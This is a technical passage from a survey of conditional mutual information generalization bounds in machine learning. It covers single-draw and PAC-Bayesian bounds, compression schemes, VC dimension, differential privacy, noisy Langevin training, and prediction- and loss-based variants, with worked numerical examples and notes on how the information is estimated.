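i(w, u) = log( P(w | z̃, u) / P(w | z̃) )

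compares how likely the returned model was given the real coins with how likely it was given the supersample alone. Its average is CMI. Their starting point is the inequality

E[ exp( tg − t²/(2n) − i ) ] ≤ 1,

where the average is over real runs. Subtracting i in the exponent converts this average into one over redrawn coins, where Hoeffding's estimate applies. A non-negative variable with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

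g ≤ ( i + log(1/δ) ) / t + t/(2n).

Hellström and Durisi then choose the best t and obtain √(2(i + log(1/δ))/n). This step needs care, because the probability statement holds for a t fixed in advance, while the best t depends on i. The exponential moment of the squared gap avoids the problem. With t = (n − 1)/2 it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g| ≤ √( 2( i + log(√n/δ) ) / (n − 1) ),

which costs an extra ½ log n nats. For n = 10,000, i = 50 and δ = 0.01, the result is 0.109.

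This single-draw bound applies to the one model the learner returned. A PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to the gap averaged over the learner's own randomness, for the data drawn. It has the same form, but replaces i with the KL divergence between the distribution of models given the real coins and the distribution given only the supersample. Hellström (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, uses this unified approach to derive bounds on the average gap as well as high-probability bounds.

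PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds differ for a learner that only occasionally memorises its data. Suppose the learner stores all 10,000 records in 1% of runs, and its own random number determines which runs. The KL divergence is then 69 nats for every data set, and the PAC-Bayesian bound at δ = 0.01 is about 0.13, well above the averaged gap of 0.01. The information density is 0 in 99% of runs, where the single-draw bound is 0.043. In the other 1%, the information density is 6,931 nats and the single-draw bound is vacuous, as it should be when the learner has memorised the data.

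These bounds limit the difference between ghost loss and training loss. To replace the ghost loss with the population loss, Hellström and Durisi apply the bound with δ/2 in place of δ and add √(log(4/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.017 here. Together these changes raise the single-draw bound from 0.109 to 0.127.

Computing the distribution of models given only the supersample would take 2ⁿ training runs in general. One can instead use any distribution that depends on the supersample but not on the coins. The bounds remain valid but are larger on average, because the expected divergence rises by the KL divergence between the true distribution and its substitute.

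If we know only CMI, we can bound the KL divergence with Markov's inequality, but this replaces 50 nats with 50/(δ/2). At δ = 0.01 that is 10,000 nats, which makes the generalisation bound vacuous. Higher moments of the divergence give a milder dependence on δ when they are small. We can also use the conditional maximal leakage, which measures the worst case over coins and supersamples and gives a bound that grows only with log(1/δ). For the occasional memoriser, this leakage is about 6,927 nats out of a possible 6,931, even though the failure is rare.

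### Avoiding the exponential moment

Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, remove the step that loosened the bound most in the example of the k stored records, which was estimating an exponential moment. They choose the function f so that the moment equals 1 and its logarithm is zero.

For pair i, let Gᵢ be the ghost loss minus the training loss, which lies between −1 and 1. Take f = log(1 + tGᵢ) with t between −1 and 1. Under redrawn coins the average of exp(f) is the average of 1 + tGᵢ, which is exactly 1. The Donsker-Varadhan bound then reads

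E[ log(1 + tGᵢ) ] ≤ Iᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the information that the pair's loss difference carries about its coin. Wang and Mao took some of these techniques from work on coin betting. A gambler who stakes a fraction t of their money on each round multiplies it by 1 + tG. The gambler has no expected profit against fair coins, so any growth in the logarithm of their wealth must come from information about the coins.

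To extract the gap, they use log(1 + x) ≥ x − ax² for suitable a and x. The result is

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2( E[dᵢ²] + |E[Gᵢ]| ) Iᵢ ).

This bound differs from the usual per-pair bound, √(2Iᵢ), by replacing the worst-case squared loss difference of 1 with the typical one and adding a term for the gap itself. Wang and Mao call it an "oracle" bound because its right-hand side contains the quantity we want to bound.

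For the learner that stores k records, the formula gives 1.67·k/n, or 0.017 at k = 100, against a true gap of 0.01 and a square-root bound of 0.12. The improvement is also large for the mean of 100 fair coin flips. Each pair's loss difference carries about 0.0025 nats, so √(2Iᵢ) is 0.071. The expected squared difference and the gap are both 0.005, and the oracle bound is 0.0071. Solving the inequality for the gap removes the oracle term and gives

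|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ ( 2Iᵢ + √(2E[dᵢ²]Iᵢ) ),

which is 0.010 for the coin flips. This version needs only the information and the size of the loss differences. It shows that a square-root bound on the information alone gives too slow a rate whenever the loss differences shrink as n grows.

The same method works for other divergences. An f-divergence averages φ(P/Q) under Q for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and the KL divergence is the case φ(x) = x log x. Every f-divergence has a formula like the Donsker-Varadhan bound, with another function in place of the exponential. Wang and Mao again choose the test function to make the corresponding term vanish. They obtain bounds from the Jensen-Shannon divergence and from the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The squared Hellinger bound did best in their experiments. However, these measures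 may lack the chain rule that mutual information has, which relates the information about separate coins to the total. Wang and Mao also extend the method to unbounded loss differences.

### Event probabilities and other measures of dependence

A guarantee about a single run concerns the probability of an event, such as a gap above 0.3. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, obtain one by applying the data-processing inequality to the indicator of whether the event happened. If the event has probability p with the real coins and q with redrawn ones, the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters p and q is at most the divergence between the full distributions.

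In the running example, Hoeffding's estimate makes q at most 2·exp(−450) for a difference of 0.3 between ghost loss and training loss. With a divergence of 50 nats, p is then at most 11%, compared with 17% from the squared gap. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the best bound available from a test function that takes one value when the event happens and another otherwise. For the KL divergence, it matches the best earlier inequality. The occasional memoriser still limits how tight the bound can be, because every correct inequality of this kind must hold for that learner.

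Their method gives new results for other divergences. One uses the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖Q), the average under Q of the amount by which P/Q exceeds a threshold γ:

P(event) ≤ γ·Q(event) + E_γ(P‖Q).

An older inequality uses the probability under P that the ratio exceeds γ in place of E_γ. It ignores how far above γ the ratio lies, so it is never tighter. For the learner that stores everything in 1% of runs, E_γ is 0.01 at γ = 1. With n = 10,000, the probability of a difference of 0.05 or more is therefore at most 1.001%. The learner's CMI of 69 nats gives no useful limit on this probability, because the same CMI could come from a large leak in a few runs or a small leak in every run.

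*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) replaces the change of measure with Hölder's inequality. Because g averages to 0 under redrawn coins, the expected gap equals the average of (r − 1)·g under Q, where r = P/Q. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by the product of a moment of r − 1 and a moment of g. V_α uses the moment of order α for the ratio, so the bound requires a moment of order α/(α − 1) for the loss.

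At α = 1 the measure is the summed absolute difference between the two distributions' probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. For the learner that stores everything in 1% of runs, this gives a bound of 0.02, compared with a true gap of 0.01 and a CMI bound of 0.12. However, the other factor in the bound is then the largest possible deviation of the loss, which often does not shrink as n grows. At α = 2 that factor is a standard deviation, which shrinks like 1/√n.

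When α > 2, the bound only requires the loss to have a finite moment of some order below 2, so the bound can be finite even if the loss has infinite variance. At α = 3, for example, a finite moment of order 1.5 is enough, but the factor that depends on n is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01.

V_α can be enormous because it uses the ratio without taking its logarithm. If a learner stores 30 of its 10,000 records, the ratio is 2³⁰ when the coins match, and V₂ is about 33,000. Even with the exact standard deviation of g, the α = 2 bound is about 18, whereas the CMI bound is 0.064 and the true gap is 0.003. No value of α reproduces the mutual-information bound, because mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio, while V_α averages a power of it. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues therefore also derive versions that use a model's outputs or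 losses on the supersample in place of the model. They conclude that the best α depends on the algorithm, the loss and the data distribution.

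## Learning algorithms with provably small CMI

Computing CMI exactly can take 2ⁿ training runs for a single supersample, but a known property of the algorithm often gives an upper limit without any training. The simplest method is to count the different models that the learner can return for a fixed supersample, because the information about the coins is at most the log of that number. With n = 10,000, the coins have about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible outcomes, but a CMI of 50 nats, which gives a gap bound of 0.1, corresponds to only about 5 × 10²¹ equally likely models.

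### Compression schemes

Some learners use only a few of their training examples. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin, and it would find the same boundary if it were trained on only the examples nearest that boundary. Littlestone and Warmuth described such learners in 1986 as compression schemes. In a scheme of size k, one rule selects k training examples and a second rule builds the model from them.

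Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that a learner has a CMI of at most k log(2n) if its model is determined by k of its n training examples. The supersample holds 2n examples, so there are at most (2n)ᵏ ways to select k of them, and each selection fixes the model. The bound equals k log 2 + k log n. A learner that always stores the examples in positions 1 to k reveals only k log 2. The k log n term is needed for a learner that looks at the data before choosing which examples to keep, because its choice can also reveal something about the examples it left out.

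For k = 10 and n = 10,000, the CMI is at most 99 nats and the gap is at most 0.14. If the order of the ten examples does not affect the model, there are fewer possible selections, and the bounds fall to 84 nats and 0.13.

The logarithm is unavoidable for some compression schemes. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, point to schemes of size k that make no training errors but have a population loss of order k log(n)/n on some distributions. If the CMI of these schemes were of order k, their loss would have to be smaller.

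### Finite VC dimension

An empirical risk minimiser is a learner that returns a model with the lowest training loss in its class. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimiser with a CMI of at most d log n + 2. This bound is the log of e²nᵈ, an upper limit on the number of ways the class can label the 2n inputs of a supersample, which follows from the Sauer-Shelah lemma.

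With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this gives 94 nats and a gap of at most 0.14. At the same n, the bound is vacuous once d reaches 543, so it does not help with large neural networks. The compression argument also applies to these classes, because Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme (as noted by Nachum and colleagues).

Counting labellings is enough only if each labelling leads to a single model. Many models may label all 2n inputs identically, and a learner could choose a different one for each training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou exclude this with a "global consistency property", which requires that a learner that returns h on a training set also returns h if it is then given the same inputs, and any others, all labelled by h. It must therefore return h when given all 2n inputs of the supersample with h's labels, so no two possible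 outputs can share a labelling.

A learner achieves this if it breaks ties between models with the lowest training loss by returning the first in a fixed order. Suppose it returns h on the original data and h′ on the relabelled, larger data set. Since h makes no errors on the larger set, h′ makes none either, and h′ cannot come after h in the order. But h′ then agrees with h on the original inputs, so the two had the same training loss there. This means h cannot come after h′ either, so they are the same model. On a computer, the models can be ordered by their binary representations. For an arbitrary infinite class, the proof needs the well-ordering theorem, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

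The learner that encodes its training set in a threshold's digits violates the property, because new examples change those digits. Its CMI is close to the cap of 6,931 nats for n = 10,000, while the fixed-order learner's is at most 11.2 nats, although both make the same number of training errors. A 64-bit threshold can hold only 44 nats, which would still give a gap bound of 0.094, but a model with millions of parameters can encode the whole selection. The theorem therefore guarantees that a minimiser with small CMI exists, but it does not cover every minimiser that people use.

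Steinke and Zakynthinou suspected that the log n was unnecessary, and conjectured that every class has a proper learner with a CMI of order d and a small training error. Haghifam and colleagues disproved this in 2021 for data that some model in the class fits perfectly. They showed that for some classes, no proper learner reaches an expected loss of order 1/n, which a constant CMI would guarantee. Their disproof does not cover a weaker conjecture, which allows the training loss to exceed its minimum by order √(d/n).

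### Stability

Stability gives a limit on CMI in some cases where counting does not help because the learner can return a different model for every data set. Suppose the observer knows every coin except coin i. The two possible training sets then differ in one example. If the learner's output has nearly the same distribution for both, it reveals little about coin i. Because the coins are independent, CMI is at most the sum, over all n coins, of the information the output reveals about each coin when the others are known.

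A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that its CMI is at most ε²n/2, because changing one example produces a KL divergence of at most ε²/2 between the output distributions, and there are n coins. The square-root bound on the gap is then ε, whatever the sample size, so it is vacuous at ε = 1. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the CMI is at most 50 nats and the gap at most 0.1.

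A direct calculation for fair coins improves the constant. After seeing the output, an observer who knows the other coins has odds of at most e^ε to 1 on the remaining one. At ε = 0.1, the best guess is right at most 52.5% of the time, so the output carries at most 0.00125 nats about that coin. The total over all the coins is then at most 12.5 nats, a quarter of the general limit, and the bound on the generalisation gap falls to 0.05.

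An analyst can publish a count from 10,000 records with ε = 0.1 by adding Laplace noise with an average size of 10, which is 0.1% of the number of records. Training a model with many parameters privately usually takes more noise and can reduce accuracy.

The limit can be much lower when a record has few possible values. If the order of the records does not matter, the data set can be described by how many times each value occurs, and v possible values allow at most (n + 1)^(v − 1) different sets of counts. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) combines this count with privacy to bound the unconditional mutual information, which is never smaller than CMI. For two possible values, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, one of its bounds is 7.9 nats. Counting alone gives 9.2 nats, so most of the drop from 50 nats comes from the small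 number of values.

Total-variation (TV) stability is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. A learner is δ-TV stable if changing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. The information about one coin is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds the total variation distance, so Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the CMI by δn. For δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the CMI is at most 10 nats and the gap is at most 0.045.

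Total variation stability bounds CMI but not unconditional mutual information. Suppose a learner outputs one training record, chosen at random. Changing one record affects the output with probability 1/n, so δ = 1/n and the CMI is at most 1 nat, but the unconditional mutual information is infinite for continuous records. Total variation measures how often the output differs, but not how much an unusual output reveals. A rare disclosure adds little to CMI because each coin has only log 2 nats of entropy. The same reasoning covers approximate differential privacy, which relaxes the ε condition by a small additive δ.

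For TV stability, a direct analysis gives a tighter bound than CMI does. Exchanging a training example with its ghost shows that the expected gap is at most δ, which is 0.001 in the example above, while the CMI bound is 0.045. This is an exception to Steinke and Zakynthinou's statement that analysing an algorithm through CMI gives essentially the same bound as a direct analysis.

### Thresholds and other cases without the logarithm

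For the threshold learner that returns the smallest marker value among the ill patients, the compression argument limits CMI to 9.9 nats at n = 10,000. The true value is much lower because some outputs are far more likely than others. The lowest value among the ill patients in the supersample is in the training set with probability 1/2, and the learner then returns it. Otherwise it returns the second lowest with probability 1/2, or with certainty if the two values belong to the same pair. From lowest to highest, the possible outputs therefore have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until the list ends, so their entropy is below 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 nats for every n. This limits the gap to at most 0.017 at n = 10,000.

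Haghifam and colleagues' 2021 paper extends this result to stable compression schemes, in which removing an unselected training example never changes the model. If some model in the class fits the data perfectly, the CMI is at most 2k log 2. The proof considers a learner given both examples of pair i together with the other n − 1 training examples. By symmetry, the probability that it selects neither example of the pair is at least 1 − 2k/n. When it selects neither, removing either one leaves the same model, so coin i has no effect on the model. Each coin therefore contributes at most (2k/n) log 2 nats on average. Support vector machines with nine input variables have k = 10, so their CMI is at most 13.9 nats instead of 99, and the bound on the generalisation gap at n = 10,000 falls from 0.14 to 0.053.

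The same paper bounds how much a learner would reveal by publishing the list of all models that fit its training data. The bound depends on the star number of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points with a labelling that the class can produce and can still produce after any single label changes. If the star number is s, the list reveals at most 2s log 2 nats for n ≥ s. Thresholds have a star number of 2, so their list reveals at most 2.77 nats. The same limit applies to a learner that places its threshold halfway across the gap between healthy and ill patients, because its choice depends only on the list.

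A class can have a small VC dimension and a large star number. Suppose there are n ID numbers, each record contains one of them at random, and everyone is healthy. The class consists of the rule "everyone is healthy" and n rules that each label a single ID ill. Its VC dimension is 1 and its star number is n. The list of rules that fit the data shows which IDs are missing from the training set, which reveals the coin of any pair whose ghost ID is missing. With 10,000 IDs and 10,000 pairs, that is about 37% of pairs, so the list reveals at least 2,550 nats. A learner that outputs "everyone is healthy" whenever that rule fits the data reveals nothing about the coins.

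Assumptions about the data distribution can reduce CMI to almost zero. A parity rule picks some of d binary inputs and predicts whether an odd number of them equal 1. There are 2ᵈ such rules, so counting gives a limit of d log 2 nats. Now suppose the inputs are uniformly random and one parity rule produced all the labels. Every other rule agrees with it on half of all inputs, and so fits n random examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that any wrong rule fits is at most 2^(d−n). When none does, a consistent learner returns the true rule whatever the coins were. Steinke and Zakynthinou derive the limit

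CMI ≤ 2^(d−n) · (n log 2 + 1),

which tends to zero as n grows. For d = 9,980 and n = 10,000 it is 0.0066 nats, compared with 6,918 from counting. The gap bound is 0.0011, although the true gap is less than one in a million. If the inputs took only a few values, many parity rules would fit, and the learner's choice among them could reveal the coins.

### Noisy iterative training

Neural networks seldom fit any of these cases. Deterministic training on continuous data usually puts CMI at its cap, but noise during training can lower it. The Langevin algorithm moves the parameters against the gradient of the average training loss L and adds Gaussian noise at every step:

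W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(W(t)) + √(2η/β) · noise.

Here η is the learning rate and β is the inverse temperature, so a higher β means less noise.

Earlier analyses added up what each step could reveal, and their bounds kept growing with the number of steps. Haghifam and colleagues (2020) also account for what earlier steps have revealed. In their analysis, a hypothetical observer knows the supersample, every coin but one, and all past parameters, and tries to predict the next step. The only unknown is which example of the remaining pair contributes to the gradient, so the observer uses a weighted average of the two candidates' gradients, starting with equal weights.

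The true and predicted distributions of the next step are Gaussians with the same variance, 2η/β in each direction. Let D be the difference between the two candidates' gradients and e the weight on the wrong candidate. The two means are (η/n)·e·|D| apart. The KL divergence between such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which gives

βη·e²|D|² / (4n²)

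nats for the step. The square root of twice the total over all steps, averaged over pairs and runs, bounds the gap.

The observer updates the weights with a statistical test. For each candidate, the observer calculates the noise the algorithm must have added to produce the past steps. The candidate that requires less noise gets a higher weight. Once the observer has identified the training example, e is close to zero and later steps add almost nothing to the bound, even if the gradients stay large. A large difference between the gradients makes the first steps add more to the bound, but it also lets the observer identify the training example sooner.

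The improvement depends on the test. With n = 10,000, η = 0.05, β = 10,000 and gradients of length at most 5, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.25 if the weights stay at 1/2. Under the same assumptions, an earlier bound by Li, Luo and Qiao gives 0.50, and one by Negrea and colleagues gives 0.18. All three grow with the square root of the number of steps, so they are vacuous after 100,000 steps.

Haghifam and colleagues compared the bounds on image classifiers, using gradients measured during training. They used 20,000 training images for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 15,000 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and ran each setting 100 times. The table shows the results at the end of training, as percentages.

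| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| True gap | 0.88 | 0.55 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Li, Luo and Qiao's bound | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Negrea and colleagues' bound | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| CMI bound with a standard weighting | 45 | 17 | 48 | 72 |
| CMI bound with a tuned weighting | 39 | 13 | 41 | 63 |

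The improvement is largest on CIFAR10, where the network overfits most. After about 600 of the 2,300 steps, the observer could almost always identify the training example, and the bound stopped rising. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the observer did only slightly better than guessing, so the new bound stayed fairly close to the bound of Negrea and colleagues. Even the tuned bound is 1.9 times the true gap on CIFAR10 and 11 to 44 times the gap in the other settings.

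These figures depend on gradients from actual training runs. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, derive a bound that needs neither the gradients nor the number of steps. They study the continuous-time version of the algorithm, with limits or regularisation on the parameters that match their random starting distribution. The KL divergence from the parameters' current distribution to the algorithm's stationary distribution cannot increase during training. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the gap averaged over the training noise is at most

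√( (βL₀ + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where L₀ is the average training loss at the start. For β = n = 10,000, L₀ = 0.69 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.59 at any point in training. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound, not a CMI bound, and it is informative only if β is at most of order n. Harel and colleagues obtained non-vacuous but loose values for neural networks on several small binary classification problems.

Injected noise also changes the course of training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) points out that results for noisy algorithms do not directly explain why ordinary stochastic gradient descent generalises. It adds noise only in the analysis, leaving the training algorithm unchanged.

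## Measuring predictions and losses instead of parameters

A neural network's parameters usually identify its training set, even when its behaviour hardly depends on which examples it was trained on. If training is deterministic, CMI then takes its maximum value and the bound is 1.18, however well the network generalises.

Much of this information has no effect on the gap. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* that a network can store information about its training set in parameters that its predictions do not use. Access to the parameters also makes membership inference easier, because an attacker can compute a record's gradients. They therefore measure how much the predictions reveal about the training set. Later papers do the same for the losses, and then for the differences between losses,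 each time leaving out more information that does not affect the gap.

### Predictions

Functional CMI (f-CMI) is the mutual information between the coins and the model's predictions on all 2n inputs, given the supersample. For losses between 0 and 1,

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2·f-CMI / n ).

The proof is the same as for CMI, except that the predictions replace the model in the Donsker-Varadhan bound. This works because the proof uses the model only through g, the average ghost loss minus the average training loss. The predictions and the labels in the supersample determine all 2n losses, and therefore g. The model determines its predictions on the supersample, so f-CMI never exceeds CMI. The definition also covers methods without parameters, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which searches the training set for every prediction.

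The observer has to see the predictions on both examples of each pair. If a learner memorises its training set and gives one constant answer everywhere else, its ghost predictions alone reveal nothing about the coins, although its gap may be large. The training predictions alone can reveal too much. If a network perfectly classifies two equally common classes, its training predictions equal the training labels, so comparing them with the supersample reveals the coin in every pair whose labels differ, which is half of the pairs. The resulting bound would be 0.83, although the gap is zero.

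Using predictions also removes a restriction on the results for finite VC dimension. Counting labellings limits CMI only for learners that return a single model for each labelling. It limits f-CMI for every learner, because the predictions are the labelling. Harutyunyan and colleagues obtain

f-CMI ≤ d log(2en/d)

for a class of VC dimension d when 2n > d + 1. For the learner that encodes its whole training set in the digits of a threshold, this gives 10.9 nats at n = 10,000, compared with a CMI close to 6,931 nats. The bound on its gap falls from 1.18 to 0.047.

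### One pair at a time

The same proof works for a single pair, and this gives a tighter bound. Let Gᵢ again be the ghost loss minus the training loss in pair i. Under redrawn coins, the log of its exponential moment is at most t²/2, as before. For a fixed supersample, let Iᵢ be the information that the two predictions for pair i carry about coin i. The Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

E[Gᵢ] ≤ Iᵢ/t + t/2,

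and the best choice, t = √(2Iᵢ), makes the right-hand side √(2Iᵢ). Averaging over the pairs gives

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2Iᵢ),

where we also average the right-hand side over supersamples. The global proof has to use one value of t for all pairs, but here each pair has its own.

For the learner that stores the records in positions 1 to k, Iᵢ is log 2 in k pairs and 0 in the others. The per-pair bound is therefore (k/n)√(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18·k/n, while the global bound is 1.18·√(k/n). The per-pair bound requires only the values of Iᵢ, whereas the earlier derivation of 1.18·k/n also needed the actual loss differences.

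The improvement comes from taking the square root before averaging. The square root rises steeply near zero, so a little information in every pair gives a larger bound than the same total concentrated in a few pairs. If every pair carried an equal share of this learner's information, both bounds would be 1.18·√(k/n).

That happens if the learner uses its own random numbers to choose which k positions to store. Each pair then reveals its coin with probability k/n, and the per-pair bound is no better than the global one. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) gives a version that also averages over the learner's random numbers outside the square root. With the chosen positions treated as known, the bound is again 1.18·k/n. This version is not always better, because a learner's randomness can also hide the coins, and knowing the random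 numbers can reveal them.

We could also group the pairs into sets of m and measure the information about m coins at once. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the bound never gets smaller as m grows, so single pairs give the tightest bound, which is also the easiest to compute.

However, the information in single pairs cannot bound the squared gap. Suppose everyone in the population is healthy, and a learner tosses a coin of its own. On heads it predicts "healthy" for the records it has stored and "ill" for all others, and on tails it does the reverse. In each pair, one prediction is "healthy" and the other "ill", and both orders are equally likely whichever record the learner stored. Every Iᵢ is 0 and so is the expected gap, but the gap in each run is 1 or −1, so its square is always 1. The predictions for two pairs together do reveal whether the coins that chose their training records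 agree. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) has a chapter on the formal limits of bounds that use one example at a time.

Ensembles show a similar difference. If the members are randomised independently, the f-CMI of the whole ensemble is at most the sum of the members' f-CMIs, as with CMI. This bound does not hold for information about a single coin. One member's predictions may reveal only whether coins 1 and 2 agree, and another's only coin 2, so coin 1 can be worked out from both together but not from either alone.

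### Losses and loss differences

Predictions can still contain information that doesn't affect the generalisation gap. Suppose a network that recognises handwritten digits misclassifies both images in a pair, whichever one it trained on. It labels the first image "7" if that image was in the training set and "1" if not. The predictions reveal which image was in the training set, but both losses are 1 in either case, so the pair adds nothing to the gap.

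Evaluated CMI (e-CMI) uses the losses instead of the predictions. Steinke and Zakynthinou had already defined it in 2020, and Hellström and Durisi derived the per-pair bound for it. With two classes and a 0–1 loss, the CMI is the same either way, because the labels and losses together determine the predictions. With more classes, the losses no longer identify which wrong class the model predicted.

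Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, introduce loss-difference CMI (ld-CMI), which uses only the second loss in a pair minus the first. This difference is enough for the proof because Gᵢ is either the difference or its negative, depending on the coin. The two losses together can reveal more about the coin than their difference does. Suppose a model trained on the first record is right on both records, and a model trained on the second is wrong on both. The losses are then (0, 0) or (1, 1), which reveals the coin, but the difference and Gᵢ are 0 either way.

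The per-pair formula is the same at every step. The table shows what goes into it for a 0–1 loss and ten classes.

| Quantity | What the observer sees for one pair | Possible values | What no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI | The parameters | Practically unlimited | |
| f-CMI | Two predictions | 100 | Parameters that don't affect these predictions |
| e-CMI | Two losses | 4 | Which wrong class the model chose |
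| ld-CMI | The difference between the losses | 3 | Whether the model was right on both or wrong on both |

The bounds become less general as they move from parameters to predictions to losses. Lu and colleagues note that a bound based on the model itself holds for any suitable loss, while a bound based on losses holds only for the loss used to compute it. Bounding another quantity requires measuring the information again. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), for example, repeats the steps for a fairness error, going from parameters to predictions to pairs of losses.

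### Continuous losses and the supersample

None of these steps helps by itself when a deterministic learner has continuous outputs. For a fixed supersample, each of the 2ⁿ selections gives a slightly different score or loss, so even the loss difference of a single pair is enough to determine which example in the pair was used for training. The per-pair bounds for deterministic networks work because they use predicted classes or 0–1 losses, which take the same value for many selections.

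Wang and Mao's other change is to hide the supersample from the observer, who then sees only the loss difference. The coins are independent of the supersample, so hiding it can only lower the information, and the bound remains valid:

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2·I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ) ),

where Δᵢ is the loss difference in pair i. The effect can be very large. Take a learner that outputs the mean of 100 standard normal measurements, with squared error as the loss. With the supersample in view, the loss difference carries 0.69 nats about its coin. Without it, the loss difference carries about 0.00005 nats. Squared error is unbounded here, so the formula above does not apply directly. For such losses, Wang and Mao give a separate bound that adds up terms from successively finer roundings of the loss difference.

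Harutyunyan and colleagues handle continuous predictions by adding random noise to them, in the analysis only. If replacing one training example changes the model's score on that example by at most β (as a root mean square), and the loss changes by at most γ times the change in the score, then the expected gap is at most 2.83·√(γβ). For γ = 1 and β = 0.0001, this is 0.028. A direct argument that swaps the training example for a new one gives γβ, or 0.0001, so the information-based bound is about 280 times looser here.

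Hiding the supersample lowers the information but does not always give a smaller bound. Suppose 1% of examples are so unusual that a model gets them right only if it trained on them, and the model gets all other examples right. The generalisation gap is 0.01. Without the supersample, each pair's loss difference carries 0.0069 nats, and the bound is 0.12. An observer with the supersample knows which pairs contain an unusual example (about 2%) and learns the coin for each of those pairs from its loss difference. This doubles the average information but concentrates it in a few pairs. If we take the square root for each supersample before averaging, the bound is 0.023.

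Dong and colleagues add a step that converts each loss into a binary variable. Their result is exactly tight for any bounded loss, so Lu and colleagues place it last in their order from loosest to tightest, after f-CMI, e-CMI and the loss difference without the supersample.

### Estimating the information

For a neural network there is usually no formula for Iᵢ, so researchers estimate it by training the network many times. They draw 2n examples from a data set and pair them to form a supersample. They then flip the n coins, train on the selected examples and record the predictions or losses on all 2n. They repeat this with new coin flips and the same supersample. For each pair they count how often each outcome occurred with each value of the coin, and put these frequencies into the definition of mutual information, which gives a plug-in estimate of Iᵢ. They then compute √(2Iᵢ) and average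 it over the pairs and over several supersamples.

A few dozen runs give a usable table for each pair, because each run provides an outcome for all n pairs. For each sample size, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their network for handwritten digits 150 times, with 30 selections for each of five supersamples. For colour photographs, they used one supersample and 40 selections. The experiments still took two to three days on 16 graphics processors.

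The bound without the supersample takes less computation to estimate, because each run can use new examples. If the learner also ignores the order of its records, all pairs have the same distribution, so a single run gives n dependent observations of the loss difference and its coin.

Estimates of mutual information from small tables of counts are biased. Mutual information is never negative, so random variation in the counts tends to push a value near zero upwards. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the bias as of order 1/k for k selections. For example, suppose two binary predictions vary freely from run to run and are independent of the coin. The true information is zero, but 30 runs give an average bound of about 0.3. Using the three values of a loss difference instead of the four pairs of predictions gives about 0.23. Part of the measured advantage of the later quantities may therefore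 come from easier estimation.

Estimates can also be too low. Suppose a network gets an example wrong in 1% of the runs that leave it out of the training set, and in none of the runs that include it. The pair's true contribution to the bound is 0.083. In 30 runs the example is left out about 15 times, so there is an 86% chance that the error never occurs and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is about 0.03.

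For continuous values, a common method replaces the table with nearest neighbours. For each run, it finds the closest runs with the same coin value and counts how many runs with either value lie within that distance. If neighbouring runs mostly share a coin value, the estimate is high. The method assumes the values are smoothly distributed, which is false for a deterministic learner and a fixed supersample. The true information in that case is log 2, but a few dozen runs are too few to detect this, and the estimate may be close to zero. Inserting that estimate into the formula can give a number far below the bound the theorem guarantees. The problem goes away if we hide the supersample and draw new examples for every run.

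An estimated bound thus doesn't certify that the gap is small. Certification would require a confidence interval for the information, and these experiments average over only one to five supersamples, too few to give a narrow interval. When ghost examples are available, measuring the model's loss on them is also a much easier way to certify it. With 20,000 ghost examples and one training run, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the population loss is at most 1.1 percentage points above the average ghost loss, with 99% probability. The experiments are mainly useful for testing whether the information explains the gap.

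### Measurements on neural networks

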